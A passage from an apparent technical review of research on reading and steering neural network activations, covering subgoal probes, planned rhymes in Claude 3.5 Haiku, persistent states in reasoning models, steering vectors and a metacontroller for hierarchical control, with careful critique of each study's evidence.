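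Probe accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% near the middle of the network. The four subgoals occur equally often in the pretraining tasks, so guessing would score about 25%. The early layers therefore hold little linearly readable information about the subgoal, and the network must compute most of it before the middle layers.

Even 50% is well below the accuracy possible from the recordings. Once the expert has stepped on colour 0, it can only be pursuing 0-1, and after each completed subgoal only two others can follow. If every walk from one colour to the next took equally long, an observer who knew these rules but ignored the direction of movement would be right about 71% of the time. If the reported accuracy weights all steps equally, as the training loss does, then either the network does not keep all the available information or a linear probe misses some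 of it. Predicting the next move mainly requires the location of the next cell, which a network could encode without keeping the subgoal's identity in a linearly readable form.

Probes near the output did worse on base models trained for more than 100,000 steps, and the grid-world base models in the main experiments were trained for 256,000. The last layers may keep only the information needed for the next move. Because different subgoals often call for the same move, little information about which subgoal is active would remain there. Nobody has tested this explanation. The decline does not seem to indicate a worse model, since longer pretraining generally made controllers in the middle of the network work better on the test task.

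The transformer was probed while it processed an expert's behavior, not while it generated its own moves, so the probes are best described as decoding a belief about another agent's goal. The network may or may not use that belief as a plan when it acts. Kobayashi and colleagues ran these probes only in the grid world, so their results provide no such evidence for the ant.

### Planned words in text

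Most evidence about planning in language models concerns much shorter spans. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, *Future Lens* (2023) found that a single hidden state has some power to predict up to four tokens ahead. A model could anticipate those few words by recognising a common phrase.

Looking further ahead helps a model write rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied rhyming couplets written by Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They read its activations through learned features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. After a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then ended that line with "rabbit".

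They then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". These edits changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, which would not happen if the early features were a by-product that later computation did not use. This is stronger evidence of a plan than any probe provides. However, the plan covers only a single line, and it specifies a final word rather than a skill that the model could reuse in a new order.

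### Persistent states in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting states over whole written solutions, without deciding in advance what the states should mean. They compared four base language models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with counterparts tuned for reasoning. Three of the counterparts were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they learned to imitate that model's written reasoning. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks and one benchmark of broader knowledge.

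Each model solved the problems in its own words. Harrasse and colleagues split the solutions into sentences and took the residual stream at the last token of each sentence, at one chosen layer. One time step in their analysis is therefore a sentence. An encoder network compressed each activation into a shorter vector $z_t$, after training to place neighbouring sentences close together and unrelated ones further apart. To the resulting series they fitted a switching dynamical system:

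$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij}, \qquad z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

At each sentence, the system is in one of $K$ hidden states. Each state has its own linear rule, given by $A$ and $b$, for how the vector changes by the next sentence, with random noise $\varepsilon_t$. The diagonal entry $T_{ii}$ is the probability of staying in state $i$, so a state with $T_{ii} = 0.7$ lasts 3.3 sentences on average, and one with $T_{ii} = 0.9$ lasts 10. The fitting procedure alternated between estimating which state each sentence belonged to and re-estimating the rules. $K$ was chosen using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

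The equations resemble the switch and code in the metacontroller theory, but here they only describe activations that the model has already produced.

| Model pair (base → reasoning) | Staying probability | Effective states | Distance from uniform switching | Staying probability − 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
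| Qwen-14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5/QwQ-32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The staying probability rose clearly for Llama-8B and the 32B pair, barely rose for Qwen-1.5B, and fell slightly for Qwen-14B. Harrasse and colleagues therefore emphasise the fourth column, which measures how far the rows of $T$ are from uniform. This value rose in every pair, and they interpret the rise as more differentiated transitions.

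That column adds almost no information beyond the two before it. If each switch to another state is less likely than $1/K$, the distance for a row is exactly $T_{ii} - 1/K$. Applying this formula to the averages gives the last column, which is within 0.02 of every reported value. So for Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B, nearly all of the rise comes from the larger number of states. Tuned models tend to write longer solutions, and more sentences make it easier to justify extra states under the selection criterion.

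Fixing the number of states at five makes the test fairer and gives better evidence for persistence. On grade-school problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved correctly, the average stretch in one state lasted 2.86 sentences in the base model and 8.65 in the tuned model. For Qwen-1.5B, the figures were 2.18 and 4.73. Greater accuracy alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

Harrasse and colleagues also checked whether their method had created the persistence. The encoder learns to put neighbouring sentences close together, which could make any series look stable. They retrained it on random pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same solution, and the tuned models still had the higher staying probability in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Removing the fitting term meant to favour persistence barely changed the results. When they shuffled the sentences, stretches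 became shorter, and the switching system predicted the next vector worse than a single linear rule did.

With the sentences in their true order, the switching system predicted better than a single rule. In all six comparisons that Harrasse and colleagues tabulate, the gain in variance explained was larger for the base model (0.062 to 0.116) than for its tuned counterpart (0.035 to 0.064). Knowing the state therefore helps less in predicting what comes next in tuned models, even though they stay in a state for longer.

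The comparison is also hard to interpret because each model was processing its own text. A tuned model might spend ten sentences checking an answer, and its activations would reflect checking throughout simply because the text is about checking. Running both models on the same text would help separate a change in the network from a change in writing style, but none of the reported controls does this.

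The states seem to correspond to kinds of activity. Another language model labelled each sentence by its role in the solution. In the tuned Qwen-1.5B, one state contained 78% of the sentences labelled as managing uncertainty and 68% of those labelled as checking earlier work. These states are evidence of organisation in time, but not necessarily of subgoals, because checking is a way of working and has no definite end, unlike an aim such as "reach the red cell".

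The cause of the persistence is also unclear. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewards for whole solutions favour consistent strategies, while next-token prediction does not. Yet three of their four tuned models learned by imitation. When they tuned Llama-3.1-8B themselves on 100,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the number of states in use on the harder mathematics benchmark rose from 2 to 9 early in training, but the staying probability fell. They suggest that persistence may require longer or more extensive training.

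To test whether the states affect behaviour, they steered base models towards the state transitions of their tuned counterparts. Every 20 tokens, they identified the nearest state and added a vector that pushed the activation towards the state most likely to follow. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the edits, it solved 22% to 60% of them at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

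The base score is zero because of how Harrasse and colleagues selected the problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. In eight fresh attempts, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once without any edit. They report neither fresh unedited attempts nor a random edit of the same size, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the transplanted states.

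They had more convincing success using the states to choose between drafts. Their method starts four solutions, scores the openings partly by the states they pass through, and continues the highest-scoring one. In 11 of 12 settings, it beat self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several solutions. The average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. Choosing between drafts only requires the states to predict success, so it can work even if the model doesn't respond to changes in them.

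### Procedures before strategy

Behaviour during training provides a different kind of evidence for hierarchy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, describe two phases. At first, procedural errors limit a model's performance, and it improves by making fewer of them. Later gains come mainly from exploring and mastering high-level strategies. The paper connects these phases to familiar changes in models' outputs during training, such as longer answers and "aha moments".

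They also argue that methods such as GRPO weaken the learning signal by spreading it over all tokens. Their alternative concentrates the signal on tokens that express planning, and they report that this method significantly outperforms strong baselines. This result supports the idea that strategic choices should be credited separately, which also motivates options.

The order of the phases could still come from the task. A good strategy earns no reward if the arithmetic that follows is wrong, so reinforcement learning can hardly favour one strategy over another until the procedures work. A network that does not separate strategy from procedure internally might learn in the same order. Kobayashi and colleagues also claim that pretraining alone produces a hierarchy in their base models, but the two phases cannot show this because they arise during reinforcement learning.

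### Readable properties and usable handles

A probe can be accurate even when its direction is useless for control. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and both equal 2 when the red cell is to the right and −2 when it is to the left. Later layers use only the second number to choose a move. A probe that reads the first number is right every time, but changing that number from 2 to −2 reverses the probe's output without changing the move. Recorded activations alone can't show which number the later layers use, because the two numbers are always equal in them.

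An edit may also fail because it comes after the network has already used the information, or because later layers recover the original value from an unedited copy at another position. In the grid world, too, subgoals remain easy to read right up to the output, but control works best from the middle layers.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reading activations with editing them in the language model gpt-oss-20b, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a 9 by 9 grid as text and had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasoned in writing and then chose one of four moves. To track which move it preferred as it reasoned, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and measured the probability of each move if the model had to answer immediately.

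The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. Okcu and colleagues then trained a nonlinear readout on the activations of up to twelve tokens just before the forced answer. It predicted

$$1 - \frac{H(\pi)}{\log 4}$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the four move probabilities. This number is 0 when all four moves are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. On held-out data, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.771. Much of that is available without activations, since a baseline based on the length of the reasoning reached 0.644.

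Adding a steering vector associated with a chosen move at the same twelve positions switched the model to that move in 3.6% of cases at the reported strength, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. Transplanting a few dimensions from another decision never produced the intended move, but replacing the entire state at all twelve positions did so in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

Changing the text worked far better than editing activations. Okcu and colleagues appended one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched when its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The preference could therefore be changed just before the answer, although the activation edits mostly failed to change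 it. One likely reason is that the model could still attend to a lot of unedited reasoning, since the median trace had 1,480 tokens.

The 0.771 and 3.6% results are hard to compare directly because the readout predicts how decided the model is, whereas the steering vector was meant to change which move it prefers. A direction that raises certainty need not favour any particular move. The experiment covers one model and one grid layout, and Okcu and colleagues state that their results do not rule out a causal role for the represented information. They also had no steering direction known to work in this model, so the 3.6% could reflect a badly chosen edit or a place in the network where no small edit would work.

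## Fixed edits learned from labels or rewards

Researchers can find an activation edit in several ways. One simple recipe takes averages. Turner and colleagues described activation addition for language models in 2023. A later contrastive version collects activations from examples that show a behaviour, $\mathcal{D}_+$, and from examples that do not, $\mathcal{D}_-$, and adds the difference between the two means:

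$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_+}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_-}[h]\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Someone has to sort the examples, but nothing needs training.

Learning an edit by gradient descent on labelled behaviour takes more work. Researchers insert an edit with adjustable parameters into the frozen model and train those parameters until the edited model gives the labelled behaviour a high probability. Representation finetuning (ReFT; Wu et al., 2024) learns low-rank edits to hidden activations. A reward can replace the labels when people can score attempts at the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it.

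### Why averages can miss a decision

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) describes a small grid world in which averaging fails. Two routes lead from the start to the goal, and a feedforward policy already reaches the goal by either one. In the first test, the edit is meant to make the policy prefer the upper route, which it takes 43% of the time before editing. In the second, the edit is meant to make it prefer the lower route.

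This policy's activations depend only on the agent's current observation. At the fork, attempts that go up and attempts that go down have the same activation, so their contrast is $h - h = 0$. Averaging over whole attempts gives a nonzero vector, but that vector reflects the places the agent reaches after it has chosen.

Their alternative uses the policy gradient, taken with respect to the activation instead of the weights:

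$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t - b(o_t))\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\big]$$

$G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards, and $b(o_t)$ is a baseline that reduces noise. A further factor corrects for attempts that come from a different policy. The result is an ordinary steering vector, which the researchers scale to change the action probabilities by a chosen amount.

An example with a one-number activation shows why this works at the fork. Let the activation $h$ be the log-odds of going up, with the probability of going up at 0.43. As $h$ increases, the log-probability of "up" changes at a rate of 0.57 and that of "down" at a rate of −0.43. If one upward attempt scores +1 and one downward attempt scores −1, multiplying each rate by its score and averaging gives $(0.57 + 0.43)/2 = 0.5$. This is positive, so it pushes $h$ up and makes the upper route more likely.

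| Method | Takes upper route when wanted | Takes lower route when wanted |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41% | 52% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% |

Policy gradient steering nearly matched fine-tuning while storing 32 numbers instead of 484. A single demonstration of each route was enough for almost the same result.

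Sequence models partly avoid the problem with averages because their activations also reflect earlier observations. But two recordings with different subgoals can begin identically, and a contrast between their activations at the first step would then also be zero.

The same method produced a lasting change in simulated football, where Poupart and colleagues applied one vector throughout full matches to a team that rarely passed. The team's completed passes rose from an average of 6.0 to 29.8 per match, compared with 5.6 under a random vector, though matches varied widely. Other teams responded less well. When the researchers fitted a passing vector to another team's own matches, that team's average fell from 70.2 passes to 28.2.

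A chess experiment tested whether separate vectors work together. It used Maia-1500, a network that predicts human players' moves, with one vector each for forks, pins and skewers, each fitted on 40 puzzles. On new puzzles, each vector alone raised the log-probability of the right move by an average of 0.403, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 1.5. With all three active, the gain was 0.804, a factor of about 2.2.

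Since the gain on each tactic grew when the other vectors were present, the three vectors probably all make tactical moves in general more likely. That overlap helps in chess but would be harmful in the colour-visiting tasks, where an edit for red must not also attract the agent to blue. The chess test also adds the edits together at one moment, so it doesn't show that they work when applied one after another in a new order.

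### How much of tuning a fixed edit can reproduce

Reinforcement learning can also improve a steering vector over many rounds of attempts. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training steering vectors alone can recover the reasoning performance of fully tuned language models on standard mathematics benchmarks. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, vectors trained from zero on a frozen image generator, using the reward but not the tuned models, produced larger gains than two fully tuned versions. Participants in a user study rated the resulting images about as highly as those of the tuned models.

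The language-model paper concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities the pretrained network already has. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a similar view, common in the field, that steering vectors amplify existing features. This explanation is plausible because a constant vector has little room to encode a method for solving equations. However, the evidence comes from particular models and tasks, and the first paper acknowledges that other tasks may need more capacity than steering vectors have.

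Robot policies provide a more detailed case. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their main model, $\pi_{0.5}$, starts with random noise and refines it over several steps into a short series of movements. Before each attention or feedforward operation, it computes

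$$z = (1+s)\odot \mathrm{RMS}(h) + b$$

where RMS rescales the activation $h$ to a standard size, $s$ stretches or shrinks each coordinate, and $b$ shifts it. Both $s$ and $b$ depend only on the refinement step. They are the same for every image and instruction, and at every stage of the robot's task.

Reinforcement learning changes $b_{\text{base}}$ into $b_{\text{RL}}$. Oh and colleagues took that difference and added it to the untuned policy at all these places, leaving the other parameters alone:

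$$b = b_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(b_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{base}})$$

They tried four strengths $\alpha$ on five sets of simulated manipulation tasks, three of them from a benchmark called LIBERO.

| Task set | Untuned success | Gain from tuning | Gain from best edit | Share recovered | Share at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 82.8% | 10.8 points | 5.4 points | 50.0% | 15% |
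| LIBERO Object | 95.4% | 3.8 points | 3.4 points | 89.5% | 58% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0% | 11.6 points | 7.0 points | 60.3% | 60% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 46.9 points | 21.6 points | 46.1% | 28% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 26.4 points | 16.6 points | 62.9% | 63% |

The reported shares are somewhat inflated because each uses the best of the four strengths. At $\alpha = 1$, which reproduces the shift that tuning made, the share for LIBERO Goal drops from half to about 15%. The 89.5% for LIBERO Object is also less impressive because the untuned policy already succeeded 95.4% of the time.

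Oh and colleagues got better results with a larger fixed edit. They transferred the whole component that computes these scales and shifts, along with a third set of vectors that control how strongly each operation contributes. With this edit, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 87.5% on ManiSkill, compared with 89.1% for the fully tuned policy. A similar transfer in another robot model, GR00T N1.5, recovered only about a fifth of the gain on LIBERO.

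All these robot edits come from models already tuned with reinforcement learning. They show that a fixed change to the activations can capture much of what a model learns from tuning, but they do not provide a way to find that change without tuning. The image-generator result is stronger in this respect because its vectors were trained from reward alone.

The robot edits also do not select subgoals. An edit that stays the same throughout a task cannot make the robot switch from grasping a cup to putting it down. The frozen policy must determine that sequence from the camera images and the instruction, while the edit makes it more reliable.

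### One controller for each subgoal

The colour-visiting tasks need different edits at different times. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained one linear controller per subgoal, using labels that named the subgoal the expert was pursuing at each step. With the base model frozen, they minimised

$$L(\phi) = \sum_t -\ln p_{\theta,\phi}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the label and $\phi$ the controller parameters. The label selects a matrix $U^{(g_t)}$, and the edit $e + U^{(g_t)}e$ goes into the residual stream at one layer. In the implementation, a decoder network receives the subgoal's number and outputs the matrix, so training adjusts the decoder.

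The training recordings showed the same kinds of task as the pretraining data, in the same orders. For the ant, the researchers used cleaner recordings, in which the expert always applied its average torque instead of one sampled around that average.

Each environment has four subgoals. The rank-16 controllers for the grid world contain 32,768 numbers in total, about 1% as many as the transformer's layers, and the full matrices for the ant contain 262,144. Four steering vectors would need only 1,024. Kobayashi and colleagues did not compare the controllers with steering vectors in this experiment, so it does not establish whether the subgoals require matrices.

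For the test, the researchers switched the controllers on in the correct order, again using the true subgoal labels. The edited models completed the longer, reordered tasks with a high success rate in both environments. The unedited models complete such a task about once in a million attempts.

Completing a task requires reaching every subgoal in the sequence, so small errors add up. If the grid-world controllers were equally reliable on all six subgoals, they would need to be about 96% reliable on each to complete 80% of the tasks.

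The new order is a demanding test because the edit specifies a different subgoal from the ones that usually follow the history. After 0-1, for example, the history makes 4-5 or 6-7 likely, but the test activates the controller for 2-3. During controller training, the labels never conflicted with the familiar orders. The controllers' success therefore suggests that they specify a subgoal independently of its usual place in a sequence, so it can be reused as a temporally extended action.

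A sceptic could reply that the controllers learned these skills from the labelled recordings and owe little to pretraining. Training the same controllers inside a network with random weights would test this directly, but Kobayashi and colleagues report no such comparison. They did vary how they pretrained the grid-world models while training the controllers in the same way, and the results depended on the base model:

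- Longer pretraining generally improved success on the test task, in models with four, six and eight layers.
- Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, helped in moderation and hurt when it was too strong.
- Some training on predicting the next observation helped. When this part of the loss had very little weight, some models completely failed to develop usable subgoal representations.
- Random moves in the pretraining recordings did little harm.

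These differences are good evidence that the controllers rely on something the base model learned. They also weaken the claim that a base model can learn this from predicting actions alone, because some models with little observation prediction failed. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that those failures are specific to their environment.

### Why the middle layers work best

The researchers also tested the controller at different layers in base models of different depths. Success was highest near the middle layer in both environments, but linear probes could read the grid-world subgoal at layers from the middle almost to the output.

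This fits the idea that the network turns a subgoal into a single move over several layers, since an edit in the middle can change the subgoal and the later layers can then compute the move. After the last layer, only the final readout remains, so the matrix would have to produce the right move almost by itself. The activation would then have to contain directions to every possible subgoal, but the network needs only the direction to the current one to predict the expert's next move.

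An edit can also come at too early a layer. Near the input, the network may not yet have combined the positions of the agent, walls and colours into a form that a single matrix can use. Later layers may then infer a different subgoal from the history and override the edit.

In other models, the best layers for probing and steering also differ, but not always in the same direction. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared them in three models that process text, sound and images. They added vectors for emotions such as joy and used a separate classifier to measure how strongly the resulting text expressed them. The best layers for steering were 48% to 74% of the way through the networks, while the best layers for probing ranged from 29% to 100%. In one model, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for probing.

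Their explanation is based on the product of how readable the concept is at a layer and how much the remaining layers can still do with a change. Readability is low in early layers, and little computation remains after the last ones. The product can therefore peak in the middle even if readability rises all the way to the output.

The headline comparison exaggerates the gap between steering where probes worked best and steering at earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, steering at the layer where probes worked best raised the joy score by 0.021, about the same as a random vector. Steering four earlier layers together raised it by 0.549, or 26 times as much. But editing only layer 18, one of those four, raised it by 0.152, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Most of the 26-fold difference could therefore come from editing four layers instead of one.

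In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a language model at one layer with a probe's weights changed the activations there, but the effect faded within a few layers and left the behaviour unchanged. The researchers describe this fading as self-repair by the later layers. When they steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

Probe accuracy can be a useful guide to which layer to steer, but only in some models. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering across the layers of the speech model Whisper, where layer 9 was best for probing speakers' sex or gender and layer 23 was best for steering. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent.

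Which layer seems easiest to read also depends on the readout method. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a linear readout of answers from the language model Gemma-2-2B scored zero through layer 15, and its score rose sharply from layer 18. On geography questions the score never exceeded 28%, while a nonlinear probe reached 100%. A low linear score in the middle of a network therefore doesn't mean the information is absent. Researchers who want to steer a model have to test edits directly at several depths.

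### What the experimenter still supplies

In the labelled experiment, the frozen model and the controllers produce the behaviour within each subgoal. The ant walks and turns, and the grid-world agent finds its way around walls, without further instructions. The experimenter's labels determine when each subgoal ends and which one comes next.

The experiment therefore shows that researchers can trigger reusable behaviour from inside the network. The network never had to order the subgoals itself, so the experiment does not show that it would order them usefully. It also does not show that any part of the model could determine when to switch controllers.

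The labels in the grid world do not mark one change of direction. Each subgoal is a pair of colours, and the same matrix stays in place while the agent visits both. The observations show where the colours are but not which ones the agent has already visited, so the edited transformer has to use its record of earlier steps to turn from colour 0 towards colour 1 at the right moment. The network and controller have therefore learned the order within each pair, but the experimenter sets the order of the pairs.

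## Discovering lasting actions without labels

In the labelled experiment, the experimenter's labels determined which controller was active at each step. The metacontroller instead learns from unlabelled recordings, which do not show what the subgoals are or when they change. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the base model and trained the metacontroller to improve the edited model's predictions of the expert's next action, with a penalty on the amount of information in the metacontroller's codes.

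### From an activation to an edit

The metacontroller works at one layer near the middle of the base model. The layers below turn a recording's observations into a series of activations $e_1, \dots, e_T$. Edits cannot alter this series during training, because the lower layers take no input from the layers above them and the recording fixes the observations. The whole series is therefore available before the metacontroller makes its first edit. When the edited model acts in an environment, the edits change its actions, which affect what it observes next and therefore its later activations.

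Two small recurrent networks summarise the series. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) carries a memory of the past from step to step. A sequence embedder, which is a state-space model, condenses the entire recording, including the part after step $t$:

$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}(e_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad s = f_{\text{emb}}(e_{1:T})$$

Each summary contains 32 numbers. An encoder combines both with the current activation and proposes a controller code of eight numbers:

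$$\mu_t, \Sigma_t = f_{\text{enc}}(e_t, h_{t-1}, s), \qquad \tilde z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)$$

At the same step, a switching unit computes the gate from the activation, the memory and the code already in force:

$$\beta_t = f_{\text{switch}}(e_t, h_{t-1}, z_{t-1})$$

The gate mixes the proposal with the old code. A decoder turns the mixture into the matrix of a linear controller, which edits the activation:

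$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}, \qquad U_t = f_{\text{hyp}}(z_t), \qquad \hat e_t = e_t + U_t e_t$$

The frozen upper layers compute the action from $\hat e_t$ instead of $e_t$. The matrix stays the same while the gate is at zero.

The decoder is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as the weights of another computation. It has a hidden layer of 32 units, and for the ant it outputs the 65,536 entries of a full matrix. If its output layer is dense, that layer has about 2.1 million weights, as many as all the feedforward blocks in the ant's base model combined. The metacontroller could therefore store a good deal of what it learns from the recordings. However, it can vary the matrix only by changing the eight numbers of the code.

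Kobayashi and colleagues contrast the metacontroller with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the activation at a single moment, while the metacontroller learns to change the activation in ways that improve predictions and keeps a code from one moment to the next. They expect these differences to make the metacontroller better suited to controlling large models, but they did not compare the two experimentally.

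### A trace through five steps

An invented example with a one-number code shows how the parts work together. Let the activation hold three numbers. The first is 1 when red lies to the right and −1 when it lies to the left, the second does the same for blue, and later layers turn the third into a push to the right or left. Let the decoder produce

$$U(z) = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\ \max(z,0)&\max(-z,0)&0\end{pmatrix}$$

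A positive code then means "towards red" and a negative one "towards blue". The code starts at 0.

| Step | Where the colours lie | Activation | Proposal | Gate | New code | Push added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red right, blue left | (1, −1, 0) | 1.8 | 0.98 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 2 | Red right, blue left | (1, −1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.01 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 3 | Both left, after a detour | (−1, −1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.72 | −1.72 |
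| 4 | On red, blue left | (0, −1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.97 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| 5 | Red right, blue left | (1, −1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.01 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

Between steps 2 and 3 the code hardly changes, but the push reverses because red is now on the other side. Steps 2 and 5 have the same activation but opposite pushes because the code changed between them. The proposals at steps 2, 3 and 5 have almost no effect.

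A half-open gate at step 4 would have produced a code of about 0.11, which would not steer the agent strongly towards either colour. Mixing two useful codes can easily produce a useless one, which may be partly why training drives the gate towards 0 or 1.

### Why only the encoder uses the future

An expert's intention often becomes clear only after several moves. A walker heading for red may begin with the same three steps as one heading for green, so an encoder limited to past steps would not have enough information to identify the right code. An encoder with access to the whole recording can output "go to red" starting at the first step. Variational inference allows this because the encoder only supplies $q$, a guess about hidden causes that isn't needed after training.

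Because the encoder can see the future, it could also copy the expert's next move into the code at every step, which would improve the predictions without finding any subgoal. The information penalty discourages this by raising the loss when the code carries more information.

Noisy recordings increase the benefit of exploiting the loophole. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the metacontroller compressed the expert's behaviour into codes better when the recordings were cleaner, although base models pretrained on noisy recordings still formed usable subgoal representations. Noise probably makes compression worse because random variation in the torques cannot be predicted from the past but leaves traces in later activations. The encoder can improve the predictions by passing on this variation, but doing so puts more information into the codes and favours a new code at every step. The researchers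 therefore trained the metacontroller on clean recordings in both environments.

The switching unit cannot use later activations, even in its initial training, because it stays in use during reinforcement learning, when a policy without access to the future replaces the encoder. Some information about the future can still reach the switching unit during training through the old code $z_{t-1}$. The encoder produces that code from the whole recording, so the code could specify how long to walk as well as where to go. A policy can supply such a code too, so the switching unit could still work during reinforcement learning. Encoding the duration would help little in the colour-visiting tasks, since arrival at a cell already shows that the walk is over.

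### Where the switches fall

In both environments, the trained gate was close to 0 for most of an episode and close to 1 when the expert changed subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting segmentation essentially perfect. They point out that the loss has no term favouring rare switches or gate values near 0 and 1, whereas penalties on switching have been critical in hierarchical reinforcement learning. The ant result is more surprising because the ant's observations and torques vary continuously and the data contain no symbol for the end of a subgoal.

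In the grid world, each subgoal is a pair of colours, so the switching unit can't simply open its gate at every coloured cell. For the pair 0-1, the gate has to stay closed when the agent reaches colour 0 and open after colour 1. This timing is efficient because the expert in the recordings always continues from 0 to 1, so the encoder has no information to add at 0. After 1, the expert may continue to 4-5 or 6-7, and only a new code can indicate which.

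The gate therefore opens where the recordings branch, but these tasks were built so that every branch is also the end of a subgoal, so the experiment cannot separate the two. Making tea, for example, has distinct subgoals that almost always come in the same order, such as boiling the water and then pouring it. A metacontroller trained on recordings of tea-making might hold one code throughout, because the base model could predict each stage from the last. An agent that later needed to make pasta would then have no separate code for boiling water.

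The researchers illustrate the segmentation with three episodes from each environment. They do not report how often switches were missed or unnecessary over many episodes, although the true subgoals were known at every step and these errors would have been easy to count. The later reinforcement learning results provide indirect evidence that the switches are well timed, since badly timed ones would make new sequences hard to complete.

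### Testing the codes in new situations

Switching codes at the right time is of little use if the codes have no stable meaning. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether they do in the ant environment. They let the edited model act with codes drawn from the standard normal distribution, selected episodes in which the ant visited only one colour, and kept the code that was active at the visit. A code that was active when the ant reached blue then served as a "go to blue" code in other layouts.

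In one test, they forced a switch to this code at step 30, when the ant might already be walking towards another colour. The edit had to override the model's current course, even though the training recordings contain few examples of an agent turning back. The ant reached its target in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the metacontroller. In some of the example trajectories, the ant reverses direction after the switch.

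Another test used a transition from colour 0 to colour 1, which was missing from the training recordings. When the researchers activated the code for colour 1 after the ant had reached colour 0, success rose from 10% to 24%. Each code came from episodes in which the ant visited the matching colour first, so this test also required the code for colour 1 to work later in the sequence.

These effects are modest compared with the clean segmentation. Even with the edit, the ant missed its target in nearly two thirds of attempts in one test and about three quarters in the other. The switching plots come from a metacontroller that processes an expert's recording, with the encoder proposing codes that fit that recording. In the transfer tests, the model has to act under a code taken from another episode. The gate can open at the right moments even if many codes are imprecise, so the two results are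 compatible.

The way the researchers collected codes, which they describe as noisy, is more likely to be the main limit than the frozen model. Labelled controllers steered the ant through all four subgoals of the test task with a high success rate, so the model's upper layers can respond to linear edits much more reliably than one would expect from these percentages. An ant under a meaningless code will still step on blue sometimes, and that code will then enter the collection. If genuine "go to blue" codes succeeded 80% of the time and all the others left success at 23%, an average of 36% would mean that fewer than a quarter of the codes were genuine. The average could also be 36% if all the codes worked weakly, and the reported figures are not enough to tell which is the case.

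Kobayashi and colleagues also compared "go to blue" only with no edit, not with a different edit. Activating a code for red at the same moment would show whether blue became more likely because of the code's meaning or because any switch made the ant cover more ground. They also don't report the number of trials or margins of error for the four percentages, so readers can't judge whether the differences of 13 and 14 points could be due to chance.

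Small gains on each transition can compound over a whole sequence. The ant's test task contains three transitions, all missing from pretraining. If each succeeded independently at the measured rates, all three would succeed 1.4% of the time with the codes and 0.1% without them. A reinforcement learning agent can use this improvement even though the individual codes are unreliable, and it can search for better codes than those in this collection.

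### Rate, distortion and a useful corner

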